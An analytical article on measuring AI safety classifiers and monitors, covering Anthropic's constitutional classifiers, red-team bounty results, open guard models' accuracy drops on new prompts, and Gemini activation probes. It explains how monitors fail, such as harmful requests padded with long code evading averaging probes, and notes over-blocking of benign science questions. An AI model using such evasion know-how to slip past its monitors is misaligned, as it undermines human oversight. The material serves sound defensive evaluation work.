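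| Proxy set | Limit on false positives |
|---|---|
| WildChat, conversations with several turns | at most 0.5 points above the unguarded model |
| WildChat, single questions | at most 5% |
| OR-Bench | at most 5 points above the unguarded model |

The refusal rate on production traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, close to the first limit. But all three limits were maximums, and any of them could have determined the final thresholds, so this result is only a weak test of whether the proxy sets predicted real refusals.

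The successor system allows a better test. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, then reported the share of production traffic each refused. A retrained version of the earlier design, with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs, refused 0.073%. An "exchange classifier", a single model that reads Claude's answer together with the user's message, refused 0.038%.

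Refusal rates on WildChat were of the same order of magnitude as those on live traffic, and both systems refused a smaller share of live traffic than of WildChat. Although their thresholds were set to give the same refusal rate on WildChat, one system refused almost twice as much live traffic as the other. Part of that difference may come from the traffic, because the first system guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the second guarded Claude Opus 4, which may have attracted different users.

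A threshold set for a 0.1% refusal rate depends entirely on the highest-scoring conversations in the proxy set. If the set has $n$ conversations and the target refusal rate is $\alpha$, only about $n\alpha$ of them score above the threshold, and the relative sampling error of the resulting rate is roughly $1/\sqrt{n\alpha}$. At 0.1%, the error is about 32% with 10,000 conversations, of which ten lie above the threshold, and about 3% with a million, of which a thousand do. A larger proxy set reduces sampling error, but it doesn't correct the error that arises if real users produce more or fewer high-scoring messages than the people in the proxy set. For example, WildChat's users may have tested the chatbot's limits more often than Claude's users do, or asked for less help with programming.

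A refusal rate of 0.038%, where 0.1% was expected, means that the threshold was higher than the budget for false alarms required. A lower threshold would have caught at least as many harmful exchanges, and perhaps more, while staying within that budget. When a proxy set overstates the refusal rate, the classifier can therefore lose recall without anyone noticing.

### A month of shadow deployment

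Running a classifier on real traffic is the surest way to learn how often it will flag that traffic. In a shadow deployment, the classifier scores live messages and the operator records its decisions without acting on them, so the operator can discover a 44% refusal rate before it affects users. The inputs also arrive in their true proportions, which no proxy set can guarantee. However, attackers have no reason to change their behaviour while nothing blocks them, so a shadow deployment can't show how they will respond once the classifier is active.

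Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system this way on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The system is a cascade of two classifiers. The first is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it monitors. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the two scores together determined the final decision. The system flagged 0.05% of queries. A month of production traffic is so large that sampling error hardly matters for this figure, unlike for the 0.38%, which rests on 19 conversations.

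In its public summary, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system. Strictly, it is the share of all queries that the new system flagged, including any harmful ones. The 87% is relative to the original system's 0.38%, but the two figures differ in more than classifier quality. The 0.38% is a share of conversations, each of which may contain many queries. The original system also screened only for chemical weapons, and its figure excludes conversations that Claude had already refused on its own.

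The 0.05% rate is about a third lower than the 0.073% rate for the retrained version of the old design, which is the closer comparison because it also covered CBRN weapons and ran on production traffic. Much of the earlier fall, from 0.38% to 0.073%, may reflect a stricter threshold, since the 2025 limit on longer WildChat conversations was 0.5 percentage points and the 2026 target was 0.1%.

| System | Claude model guarded | Share of production traffic refused |
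|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, retrained | Sonnet 3.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Opus 4 | 0.038% |
| Cascade without a probe | Opus 4 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe | Sonnet 4.5 | 0.050% |

Even this comparison is imperfect. An appendix to the paper describes the rates as coming from the first week after deployment, so they cover different weeks as well as different models. The final system also refused slightly more than the two before it. Its clearest advantage over them is its lower computing overhead, which was about an eighth of the earlier cascade's.

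Cunningham and colleagues distilled the probe from a large classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. They trained it on the same kind of synthetic exchanges, but used the large classifier's soft labels instead of the hard labels from the generation process. They report in a footnote that hard and soft labels gave similar performance. This fits the suspicion that a model's probabilities carry less extra information than the vote shares of human annotators, though one result for one kind of probe isn't enough to confirm it. Training on more than about a quarter of the full set didn't improve the probe. The researchers suggest that data more representative of production traffic might yield better classifiers.

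### False alarms on science questions

An average over all traffic can hide a group of users who get far more false alarms. To look for such a group, Sharma and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick out WildChat conversations about chemistry, and sampled 1,000 of them. Claude refused 3.6% on its own. The classifiers blocked another 3.4%, or 34 conversations, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The filter didn't exclude harmful conversations, so the classifiers may have been right to block a few of the 34.

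That doubt is weaker for exam questions. The same classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a graduate-level benchmark. Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the classifiers' limited ability in advanced chemistry. They found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions at the same rate of attack detection. But a larger classifier gives up some of the benefit of distillation, which is meant to produce a small model that is cheap to run.

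A threshold set on WildChat offers little protection here, because people who chat casually with ChatGPT seldom ask graduate-level chemistry questions. In the 2026 paper, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for the probe and the separate classifiers so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the classifiers did. An operator with many scientists among its users would also need a proxy set of scientific questions.

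These problems became much more visible in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier fires, a less capable Claude model answers instead. According to the launch announcement, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That upper limit is a hundred times the earlier system's rate of 0.05%, but a session can contain many queries, and the new classifiers covered far more subjects.

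Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* (2026) reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to the weaker model, though the same question soon got a normal answer. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent tests affected by its safeguards. If the testers counted every blocked question as wrong, the classifiers would have blocked about 40% of the questions.

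Whether these are errors depends on the classifier's definition. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic explains that it deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A classifier that flags a question about protein under that rule may be applying its definition correctly, so it could score very well on accuracy and still be useless to a biology student. Anthropic therefore changed the definition by rewriting the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses. It consulted experts on the changes, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, switches to the weaker model on biology queries fell by about 85%.

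This is a strength of training on synthetic data, because a company that relied on human-labelled examples would have had to relabel them under the new rules, which could take far longer. But the 85% combines the effects of a narrower definition and a classifier that distinguishes cases better within it. Anthropic says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, meaning research that could serve good or harmful ends. That check doesn't measure how much the change reduced recall, if at all.

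Later safeguards have continued to err on the side of blocking. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic describes a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. It reports that the model's safeguards produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's did at launch but trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

### Looking for misses

All the refusal figures concern what the classifiers flagged. What they missed is a separate question, and the flag rate is almost no help in answering it. Write $q$ for the share of traffic flagged. With base rate $\pi$, recall $R$ and false positive rate $F$,

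$$q = \pi R + (1-\pi)F, \qquad \text{so} \qquad F \leq \frac{q}{1-\pi}$$

When harmful queries are rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, but the flag rate doesn't limit recall in the same way. Suppose that 10 in 100,000 queries are harmful and the classifier flags 50, a flag rate of 0.05%. Recall is 90% if the classifier caught nine of the ten and zero if it caught none, yet the false positive rate only changes from 0.041% to 0.050%. Reviewers could read the 50 flagged queries to count the harmful ones, but to calculate recall they would also need to know how many harmful queries the classifier missed.

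Anthropic therefore checks recall mainly by red-teaming, in which people or programs try to get harmful answers out of the guarded model. In the 2025 paper, the chemical-weapons system blocked about 95% of generated attacks that used disguises absent from the training data, whereas Claude without classifiers blocked 14%. This is evidence that the system generalises to new disguises, but the attacks all concerned ten chosen questions. Attacks written by people give a stronger test. In a sample of prompts from the bounty programme, Sharma and colleagues found that about 14% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 0.5% succeeded against Claude with both classifiers.

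But that bounty tested the prototype, which refused 44% of real traffic. A system that blocks nearly half of everything is naturally hard to get past, and no operator could deploy it. The later tests are more informative because they targeted systems with tolerable refusal rates. Cunningham and colleagues counted "high-risk vulnerabilities", attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The intervals below treat each discovery as an independent event:

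| System | Red-team queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers, retrained | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10–32 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1–32 |
| Cascade without a probe | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 3–21 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1–28 |

Four of the 13 attacks on the first system got all eight questions answered with at least half the detail, which nobody had managed against the prototype. The two results are compatible, but quoting the prototype's robustness alongside the later system's refusal rate is misleading because no single classifier had both.

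The counts are also too small to rank the systems with confidence. If the final system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, chance would still produce a split at least this favourable to it about 15% of the time. Red-teamers also reuse what they learn from one attempt to the next, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. Between campaigns, the researchers changed the rewards and half of the questions, and they gave the later testers sample questions with grading guides. This probably made the later campaigns harder on the classifiers, so the comparison probably understates the final system's robustness relative to the first.

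Red-teaming can't prove that a system has no weaknesses. In the bounty programme for the cascade without a probe, no attack produced answers to all the questions that were as detailed as an unguarded model's. But expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort.

A vulnerability rate from red-teaming also can't be converted into recall in deployment without knowing who sends harmful requests. The rate counts successful methods per thousand or million attempts, whereas recall depends on the mix of senders. Some senders will be less skilled than paid testers and ask plainly, which should make them easier to catch. Others may have more patience or expertise, or want something that the eight test questions didn't cover.

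Live traffic can reveal some of a classifier's misses if a second detector also checks it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that Anthropic has used since June 2026. After each answer, Claude follows a short added instruction to judge whether the conversation involved a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it concerned and how urgently a person should look at it. Business Today's *Anthropic explains how Claude flags conversations that may involve harmful activity* (2026) notes that these assessments are used for later review and don't block anything. A false positive rate of 1% is therefore tolerable, although it would be too high for a classifier that refused requests.

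Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and has helped the company improve its other classifiers. So a second detector can find a classifier's misses in deployment, at least when the two make different mistakes. On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of those that classifier labeled high priority.

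Those percentages measure agreement with another language model, and they equal recall only if that model catches everything. Suppose there are 100 harmful conversations, and the stronger classifier flags 80 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment would catch about 62 of those 80. It might also catch all of the other 20 or none, so its recall could be from 62% to 82%. Neither count includes conversations that both detectors miss. To find those, people have to label a sample of traffic that no detector has flagged, and that sample can only include traffic that the operator keeps. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that for 11 months ending in April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers did not run on conversations with its feedback contractors, and the setting that disabled them also disabled the logging.

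## Open guard models on public benchmarks and on new prompts

Anyone can download an open guard model and test it on their own prompts, which outsiders can't do with Anthropic's classifiers. Open guard models are language models that a developer has fine-tuned to label prompts or responses as safe or unsafe and then released. Well-known examples are Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. Developers usually report these models' scores on public benchmarks, which are published collections of labelled prompts. An operator needs to know whether the models are as accurate on unpublished prompts.

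### Guards built from synthetic data

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes a guard model with only 300 million parameters. The researchers started with human-written examples of each risk and prompts from public datasets. Language models paraphrased these and wrote new ones, bringing the total to a million queries, half safe and half unsafe. An "uncensored" model wrote the unsafe half, because ordinary models often refuse to write such queries.

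The researchers warn that synthetic text may lack the complexity and noise of real text, a problem they call the sim-to-real gap. Their own results show this gap. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of prompts from real chatbot users, adding 100,000 synthetic queries to the training data raised the guard's F1 from 0.49 to 0.59, but with a million it fell back to 0.55. On WildGuard, a benchmark that relies on synthetic prompts, F1 rose from 0.78 with 100,000 synthetic queries to 0.86 with a million, so a developer who tested only on WildGuard would have kept generating more data.

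Ilin and colleagues then kept only the synthetic queries that most resembled real ToxicChat prompts, and F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77. This filter needs real examples, and theirs came from the same dataset as the test. The guard's F1 on OpenAI's moderation dataset never exceeded 0.66, compared with 0.81 for the best earlier result. The researchers suspect this dataset includes kinds of harm that their training data barely covered.

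Generating harder examples made the guard worse. The researchers rewarded a generator for writing queries that the guard misclassified, and it learned to write unsafe queries when asked for safe ones and safe queries when asked for unsafe ones. This made the labels wrong, and the guard's F1 on ToxicChat fell from 0.69 to 0.57 after one round of this training and to 0.47 after two.

Singapore's Government Technology Agency wanted a guard for its applications before they had any users. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) describes one that detects off-topic prompts, such as a request for Python code sent to a chatbot about healthcare policy. The guard takes the application's instructions and the user's message as input and predicts whether the message is relevant. The researchers used GPT-4o to generate over two million such pairs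 and trained two small classifiers on them.

Both classifiers had an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out pairs. They did about as well on pairs written by Gemini, Claude and Llama models, so they can't have depended much on GPT-4o's quirks, though they may still have depended on quirks that language models share. On JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful and harmless requests, AUROC fell to 0.80 for the classifier with the slightly higher F1 on synthetic pairs and to 0.92 for the other. JailbreakBench is an awkward test for this guard because its harmless requests would also be off-topic for most applications. The agency has used the guard internally since September 2024, but the paper gives no results from live traffic.

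In *GuardFormer*, Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2024) make the stronger claim that guards trained on their synthetic data consistently beat guards trained on real data. Their pipeline generates a policy, then generates prompts that comply with it or break it, with a reason for each violation. They tested the guards on seven public datasets and four benchmarks of their own.

The GuardFormer result seems to contradict the results for ordinary text classifiers, where students trained on real text usually won, but in those experiments the real training data came from the same source as the test data. Public safety datasets each define harm differently, so a guard trained on one can do badly on another even if people wrote every example. If this explains the GuardFormer result, varied synthetic data can be better than real data that comes from a different source than the test data. That would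 help a developer who has no deployment traffic, but it wouldn't mean synthetic data is better than a sample of the operator's own traffic.

### A fall of 57 points

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy was 33.8% on the new ones. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B fell from 64.8% to 24.1%. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

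With 145 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 8 points for a score near 50%. The interval for Qwen3Guard's 33.8% runs from roughly 26% to 42%, so chance can't explain its fall. The interval for the drop in Granite's accuracy runs from about −2 to 15 points, so its true accuracy may not have fallen.

The two sets also contain different shares of harmless prompts. The study's totals imply that 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, against 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through will therefore score much better on the public set, even if it catches the same share of harmful prompts in both. The totals also allow a rough estimate of recall in each set. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts, which the published scores don't separate out:

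| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 48–49% | 19–26% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |

LlamaGuard-3-8B's accuracy fell 26 points while its recall barely changed, so nearly all of the drop comes from the different mix of prompts. The mix also explains part of Nemotron's drop, but almost none of the drop for Qwen3Guard, whose recall fell by more than 50 points.

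Granite's recall was about 50% on both sets, and Young suggests that it may be a better choice than Qwen3Guard where operators expect new attacks. The evidence for this is weak because Granite's steady recall may largely reflect how the study handled unreadable answers. Granite labeled only 12.5% of the harmful prompts "safe", so more than a third of its answers to them must have counted as neither "safe" nor "unsafe". In some of these cases, the model started answering the request instead of classifying it. An operator who blocked every prompt that got an unreadable answer would see much higher recall but also more false alarms.

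### Familiar prompts or easier prompts

Young offers two explanations for the large falls. The guards may have been trained on the public prompts or very similar ones, in which case the benchmark partly measures familiarity with those prompts. Or the new prompts may be harder, since Young describes the public ones as openly harmful and the new ones as much less explicit. The results can't prove that the guards had seen the benchmarks, as Young acknowledges. Young also chose the new prompts expecting guards to miss them, so they aren't a sample of what real users send.

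Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as harmful. One of the new prompts printed in the paper is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" Many people would consider that a reasonable question, and a guard that labels it safe may be applying its developer's policy correctly. The study's annotators agreed closely with one another (0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but they were applying the study's definition of harmful, while each guard was trained on its own developer's definition.

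Testing on the same prompts while changing only the training data can show whether a classifier does worse on new prompts because they are unfamiliar or because they are harder. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) did this with 18 datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, 105,000 items in all. The classifiers were activation probes rather than guard models, but the method would work for either. The probes had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where they trained on some items from every dataset and were tested on the rest. When Fomin left the whole test dataset out of training, AUROC fell to 0.912. On the six datasets with official test sets, leaving the dataset out lowered accuracy by between 1 and 25 points.

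The benchmark's design helps explain the gap. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can get the label right just by recognising the dataset. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from the activations 96.6% of the time. When Fomin looked only at datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, the gap still averaged 12.5 points of accuracy.

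Familiarity can therefore inflate a benchmark score considerably even when no test prompt appears in the training data. If it affects guard models to a similar degree, it probably explains part of Qwen3Guard's fall, and harder prompts and disputed labels would explain the rest. The comparison is loose, because a guard with billions of trainable parameters can memorise far more than a linear probe.

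### One guard for many kinds of harm

A guard may also fail because the operator needs it to catch harms it never learned. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) combined nine safety datasets into GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples with 15 categories of harm, from hate speech to AI agents that break their instructions. People decided the labels for only the 12,327 samples on which three language models disagreed, although the paper describes the benchmark as human-annotated. The other 62% have the label that all three models gave, so any error the models share remains in the benchmark.

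Mo and colleagues argue that it is hard to train one model to learn so many different boundaries. They built RouteGuard, in which a router sends each conversation to one or more of five specialist guards. On test data from sources used in training, its largest version classified the category of harm with a macro-F1 of 71.0, compared with 70.5 for a single Qwen3Guard-8B fine-tuned on the same data. On familiar sources, one model can apparently handle all 15 categories almost as well as several specialists.

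Both systems did much worse on ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, two sources that the researchers had kept out of training. RouteGuard's macro-F1 fell to 30.4 and Qwen3Guard's to 19.2. On the simpler task of telling safe from unsafe, Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell only from 89.0% to 81.5%, but its F1 fell from 91.3 to 36.9.

F1 depends on the base rate, and unsafe items were rarer in the held-out sources, so part of that fall says nothing about the guard. The published figures are enough to put limits on recall. If a guard correctly flags a share $t$ of all items and gets a share $e$ wrong, then

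$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t+e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{e\,F_1}{2(1-F_1)}$$

On the held-out sources, Qwen3Guard had an error rate $e$ of 18.55% and an $F_1$ of 0.369, which together imply that it correctly flagged 5.4% of all items. A fine-tuned ShieldGemma correctly flagged 15.4% of the same items, so at least 15.4% were unsafe and Qwen3Guard's recall was at most about 35%. On the familiar sources, the same calculation gives a recall of at least 84%. Qwen3Guard therefore missed most of the unsafe items from the held-out sources, which is hard to tell from its accuracy of 81.5%.

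A guard model's accuracy can fall as much on a new format as on prompts from a new source. *UNIGUARD* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested the smallest Qwen3Guard model, which has 600 million parameters. Its F1 was between 75 and 85 on four standard benchmarks of user prompts, but 9.8 on records of AI agents at work and 4.3 on a test of whether behaviour broke a written policy. The researchers then had a language model rewrite 1,000 publicly available safety cases as conversations and agent records, and retrained the guard on all the versions. F1 rose to 66.4 on the agent records and 64.8 on the policy test, and stayed about the same on the standard benchmarks.

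Synthetic data can thus repair a weakness the developer knows about in advance, but the resulting scores are still modest. If half of a test set is unsafe, a program that flags everything gets an F1 of 67. Pham and colleagues also caution that their synthetic records may be simpler than those of real agents.

### High AUROC and a failing threshold

A threshold that works on a guard developer's data may not work elsewhere. NeuralTrust set the threshold for *Prompt Guard OSS Small* (2026), a small open classifier for detecting jailbreak attempts, so that it flagged at most 1% of harmless prompts in its validation data. According to the model card, the same threshold flagged between 9.4% and 83.4% of harmless prompts on five outside datasets. Recall held up much better, at 79% to 96% on the eight outside datasets that contain attacks. Qwen3Guard made the opposite error in Young's study, missing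 harmful prompts. An operator would notice wrongly flagged prompts much sooner, because users complain when a guard blocks them. NeuralTrust keeps its training data private, so outsiders can't tell how much of it is synthetic.

AUROC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every prompt in a new domain scores higher by the same amount, their order and the AUROC within that domain stay the same. But many harmless prompts may now score above the old threshold. The operator can correct this by using harmless prompts from the new domain to set a new threshold.

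In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured the effect for detectors that read the internal signals of the model they protect. They set thresholds to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to ToxicChat. One detector flagged between 12% and 27% of ToxicChat's harmless prompts, depending on the protected model. The thresholds were based on only 200 Dolly prompts, but sampling error could explain a rise from 5% to perhaps 8%, not to 27%. Anthropic sets its thresholds on real WildChat conversations, which avoids this particular mismatch between curated and real prompts.

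Setting new thresholds on real users' prompts brought the false positive rate closer to its target. It also showed that recall was low for some types of attack even though AUROC was high, a weakness that no threshold can fix. Suppose 8% of harmless prompts score higher than every attack, and the other 92% score lower than every attack. AUROC is then 0.92. But if the operator can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold must be higher than every attack's score, so recall is zero.

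Detectors of AI-written text are fine-tuned text classifiers, like guard models, though they judge who wrote a text rather than whether it is harmful. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained RoBERTa on nine kinds of writing, such as news summaries and restaurant reviews, and tested it on a tenth, holding out each of the ten kinds in turn. The average AUROC was high, at 0.934, but the detector gave 60.4% of the human-written texts a probability of at least 95% of being machine-written.

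The AUROC was high because machine-written texts usually scored even closer to 100% than human ones. With the threshold reset for each kind of writing to flag only 1% of human texts, the detector caught 58.8% of machine-written texts on average. In a harder test, Shen and colleagues trained a detector on one benchmark and ran it on another. Its AUROC was 0.920, but with 1% of human texts flagged, it caught only 4.2% of machine-written texts.

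## Google DeepMind's Gemini probes on longer and different inputs

When a guard model does worse on new prompts, it is hard to tell why, because the subject, the wording and the mix of harmful and harmless items have usually all changed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) measures several such shifts separately. The team built activation probes for Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts asking for help with cyberattacks.

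These probes are only partly distilled. Cybersecurity experts chose and labelled the short attacks, the ordinary prompts came from real traffic and Gemini's own training data, and only the multi-turn conversations were synthetic. The study therefore can't show how a student inherits a teacher's errors. But it reports a separate error rate for each kind of shift, and a fully distilled probe would face the same shifts.

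### Nine kinds of test data

The training set was small, with 3,175 examples, of which only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. The test covered nine kinds of data, some of which the probes had never seen in training:

| Test data | Source | Same kind in training? | Same kind in validation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | Real traffic and Gemini training data | Yes | Yes |
| Short hard negatives | Experts | Yes | No |
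| Multi-turn hard negatives | Synthetic | Yes | No |
| Ordinary long prompts | Real coding requests padded with code | No | No |
| Short attacks | Experts | Yes | Yes |
| Multi-turn attacks | Synthetic | Yes | No |
| Long attacks | Harmful requests padded with code | No | No |
| Known jailbreaks | Short attacks in known disguises | No | No |
| Attacks rewritten as stories | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | No |

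The researchers chose thresholds on validation data that they deliberately made different from the test data. For example, the ordinary short prompts in the validation data contained no coding requests, while those in the test data were all about coding. If both sets had come from the same source, the thresholds would have fitted the test data better than an operator can expect in deployment.

To choose a threshold, the researchers needed a single score that combined false alarms and misses. They gave false alarms on ordinary prompts a weight of 50, misses a weight of 5, and false alarms on hard negatives a weight of 2. Their published scores fit this formula:

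$$\text{error} = \frac{50\,\bar F_{\text{ordinary}} + 5\,\bar M + 2\,\bar F_{\text{hard}}}{57}$$

Here $\bar F_{\text{ordinary}}$ is the false positive rate, averaged over the two sets of ordinary prompts, $\bar M$ is the share of attacks missed, averaged over the five attack sets, and $\bar F_{\text{hard}}$ is the false positive rate, averaged over the two sets of hard negatives. The researchers give hard negatives a low weight because they can accept an occasional false alarm on a question about cybersecurity, but want almost none on ordinary prompts.

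The formula gives one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts the same weight as ten points of missed attacks. Because attacks are rare, this still penalises each missed attack far more than each false alarm. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are attacks, ten points of misses are ten attacks, while one point of false alarms is 999 harmless prompts. One missed attack therefore counts as much as about 100 false alarms.

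A combined score can still hide a serious weakness, because missing every long attack raises a probe's error by only 1.75 points, the same increase as flagging 4% of ordinary long prompts.

### How a long prompt hides a short request

To make the long prompts, the researchers padded short requests with the contents of related GitHub code repositories, which they had Gemini recall. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came before the code, after it, or just before the last repository.

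The two older probe designs, listed first in the table below, missed most of these attacks. All the probes except the third were trained only on short inputs.

| Classifier | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 3.53% |
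| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 2.38% |
| Maximum probe | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% | 5.35% |
| Maximum probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.14% |
| Rolling-window probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 2.04% |

All but one of the table's percentages for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts. If the set was that size, the linear probe caught two of the 231. The way these probes combine information from many tokens can explain this failure, which is too large to be sampling error.

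Gemini produces a vector of activations $x_j$ for each token $j$, and a probe must turn all these vectors into one score. The linear probe scores each token with learned weights $w$ and takes the average over all $n$ tokens, a step called mean pooling:

$$f_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j$$

Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens that each score 5, the harmless tokens around it each score −1, and the probe flags any prompt whose mean score is above zero. The mean for a prompt of $n$ tokens is then $-1 + 300/n$. At 100 tokens the mean is 2, so the probe flags the prompt. At 300 tokens it is zero, so the probe no longer does. At 900,000 tokens it is −0.9997, almost the same as the −1 of a prompt with no harmful request. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help, because the mean scores of real prompts vary by far more than this difference.

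The attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It gives each token an importance $s_j$ as well as a score $v_j$, both computed from the activations, and each of its "heads" calculates

$$f_{\text{attention}} = \frac{\sum_j e^{s_j} v_j}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The probe adds up the results from all its heads and could, in principle, ignore the padding. For the 50 harmful tokens to receive half of the total weight in an $n$-token prompt, each must have $(n-50)/50$ times the weight of a harmless token. This ratio is 1 for a 100-token prompt but about 18,000 for a 900,000-token prompt. Training on short prompts doesn't require the probe to learn such a large difference in weight.

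The attention probe flagged none of the 812 ordinary long prompts and missed most of the long attacks. Kramár and colleagues write that attention probes flag too much on long inputs, but in their results the probe flagged too little. In deployment, an operator who watched only the flags would see few of them and might conclude that the classifier was working well.

The long prompts are an extreme and artificial test. Few users paste in 900,000 tokens, and a real attacker's code might itself contain signs of harm, which would make the attack easier for an averaging probe to catch. The test also doesn't show how long a prompt must be before the probes begin to fail.

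Guard models can fail at much shorter lengths. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guard models, two of them in both strict and loose settings. They placed harmful and harmless items from safety benchmarks inside neutral Wikipedia text, at total lengths from about 250 to 32,000 words. Average recall on the harmful items fell from 76% to 25%. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66% to 38% by 1,000 words. The strict version of Qwen3Guard still had 80% recall at 4,000 words but only 33% at 32,000.

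To separate the effect of padding from the effect of length, Chen and colleagues also filled the space by repeating the harmful text. Recall then fell only from 85% to 68%, so most of the original drop came from dilution. Guard models use attention internally, though they don't average token scores as the linear probe does. In the six models the researchers examined, the share of attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

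The share of harmless items that the guards correctly passed hardly changed with length, falling by 1.3 points on average. But Chen and colleagues had removed any Wikipedia text that one of their filtering guards flagged, so the padding contained few passages likely to cause a false alarm. Real documents aren't filtered this way and could cause more false alarms.

### A maximum finds the request but raises false alarms

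A probe can avoid dilution by taking the highest token score instead of the average. Kramár and colleagues call their version MultiMax. It uses several heads, each with its own learned vector $v_h$, and adds up their highest scores:

$$f_{\text{max}} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \max_j \; v_h^\top y_j$$

Here $y_j$ is the activation vector transformed by a small neural network. With one head and the scores from the earlier example, the result is 5 whether the prompt has 100 tokens or 900,000. The maximum probes therefore missed almost none of the long attacks.

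But a longer prompt also offers more chances for a harmless token to get a high score. If each harmless token exceeds the threshold with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability of a false alarm is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is one in a million, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a 1,000-token prompt and 59% for a 900,000-token prompt. Real tokens aren't independent, so the numbers will differ, but the risk still grows with length. Consistent with this, the maximum probe with 20 heads flagged 1.12% of short ordinary prompts and 82.14% of long ones. Adding up more maxima may have made the problem worse, though results for this type of probe also varied widely between training runs.

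The rolling-window probe computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest. Padding can't dilute a harmful passage much, and one odd token is less likely to trigger an alarm because its neighbours bring the average down. The probe missed 3.03% of long attacks and flagged 1.23% of long ordinary prompts.

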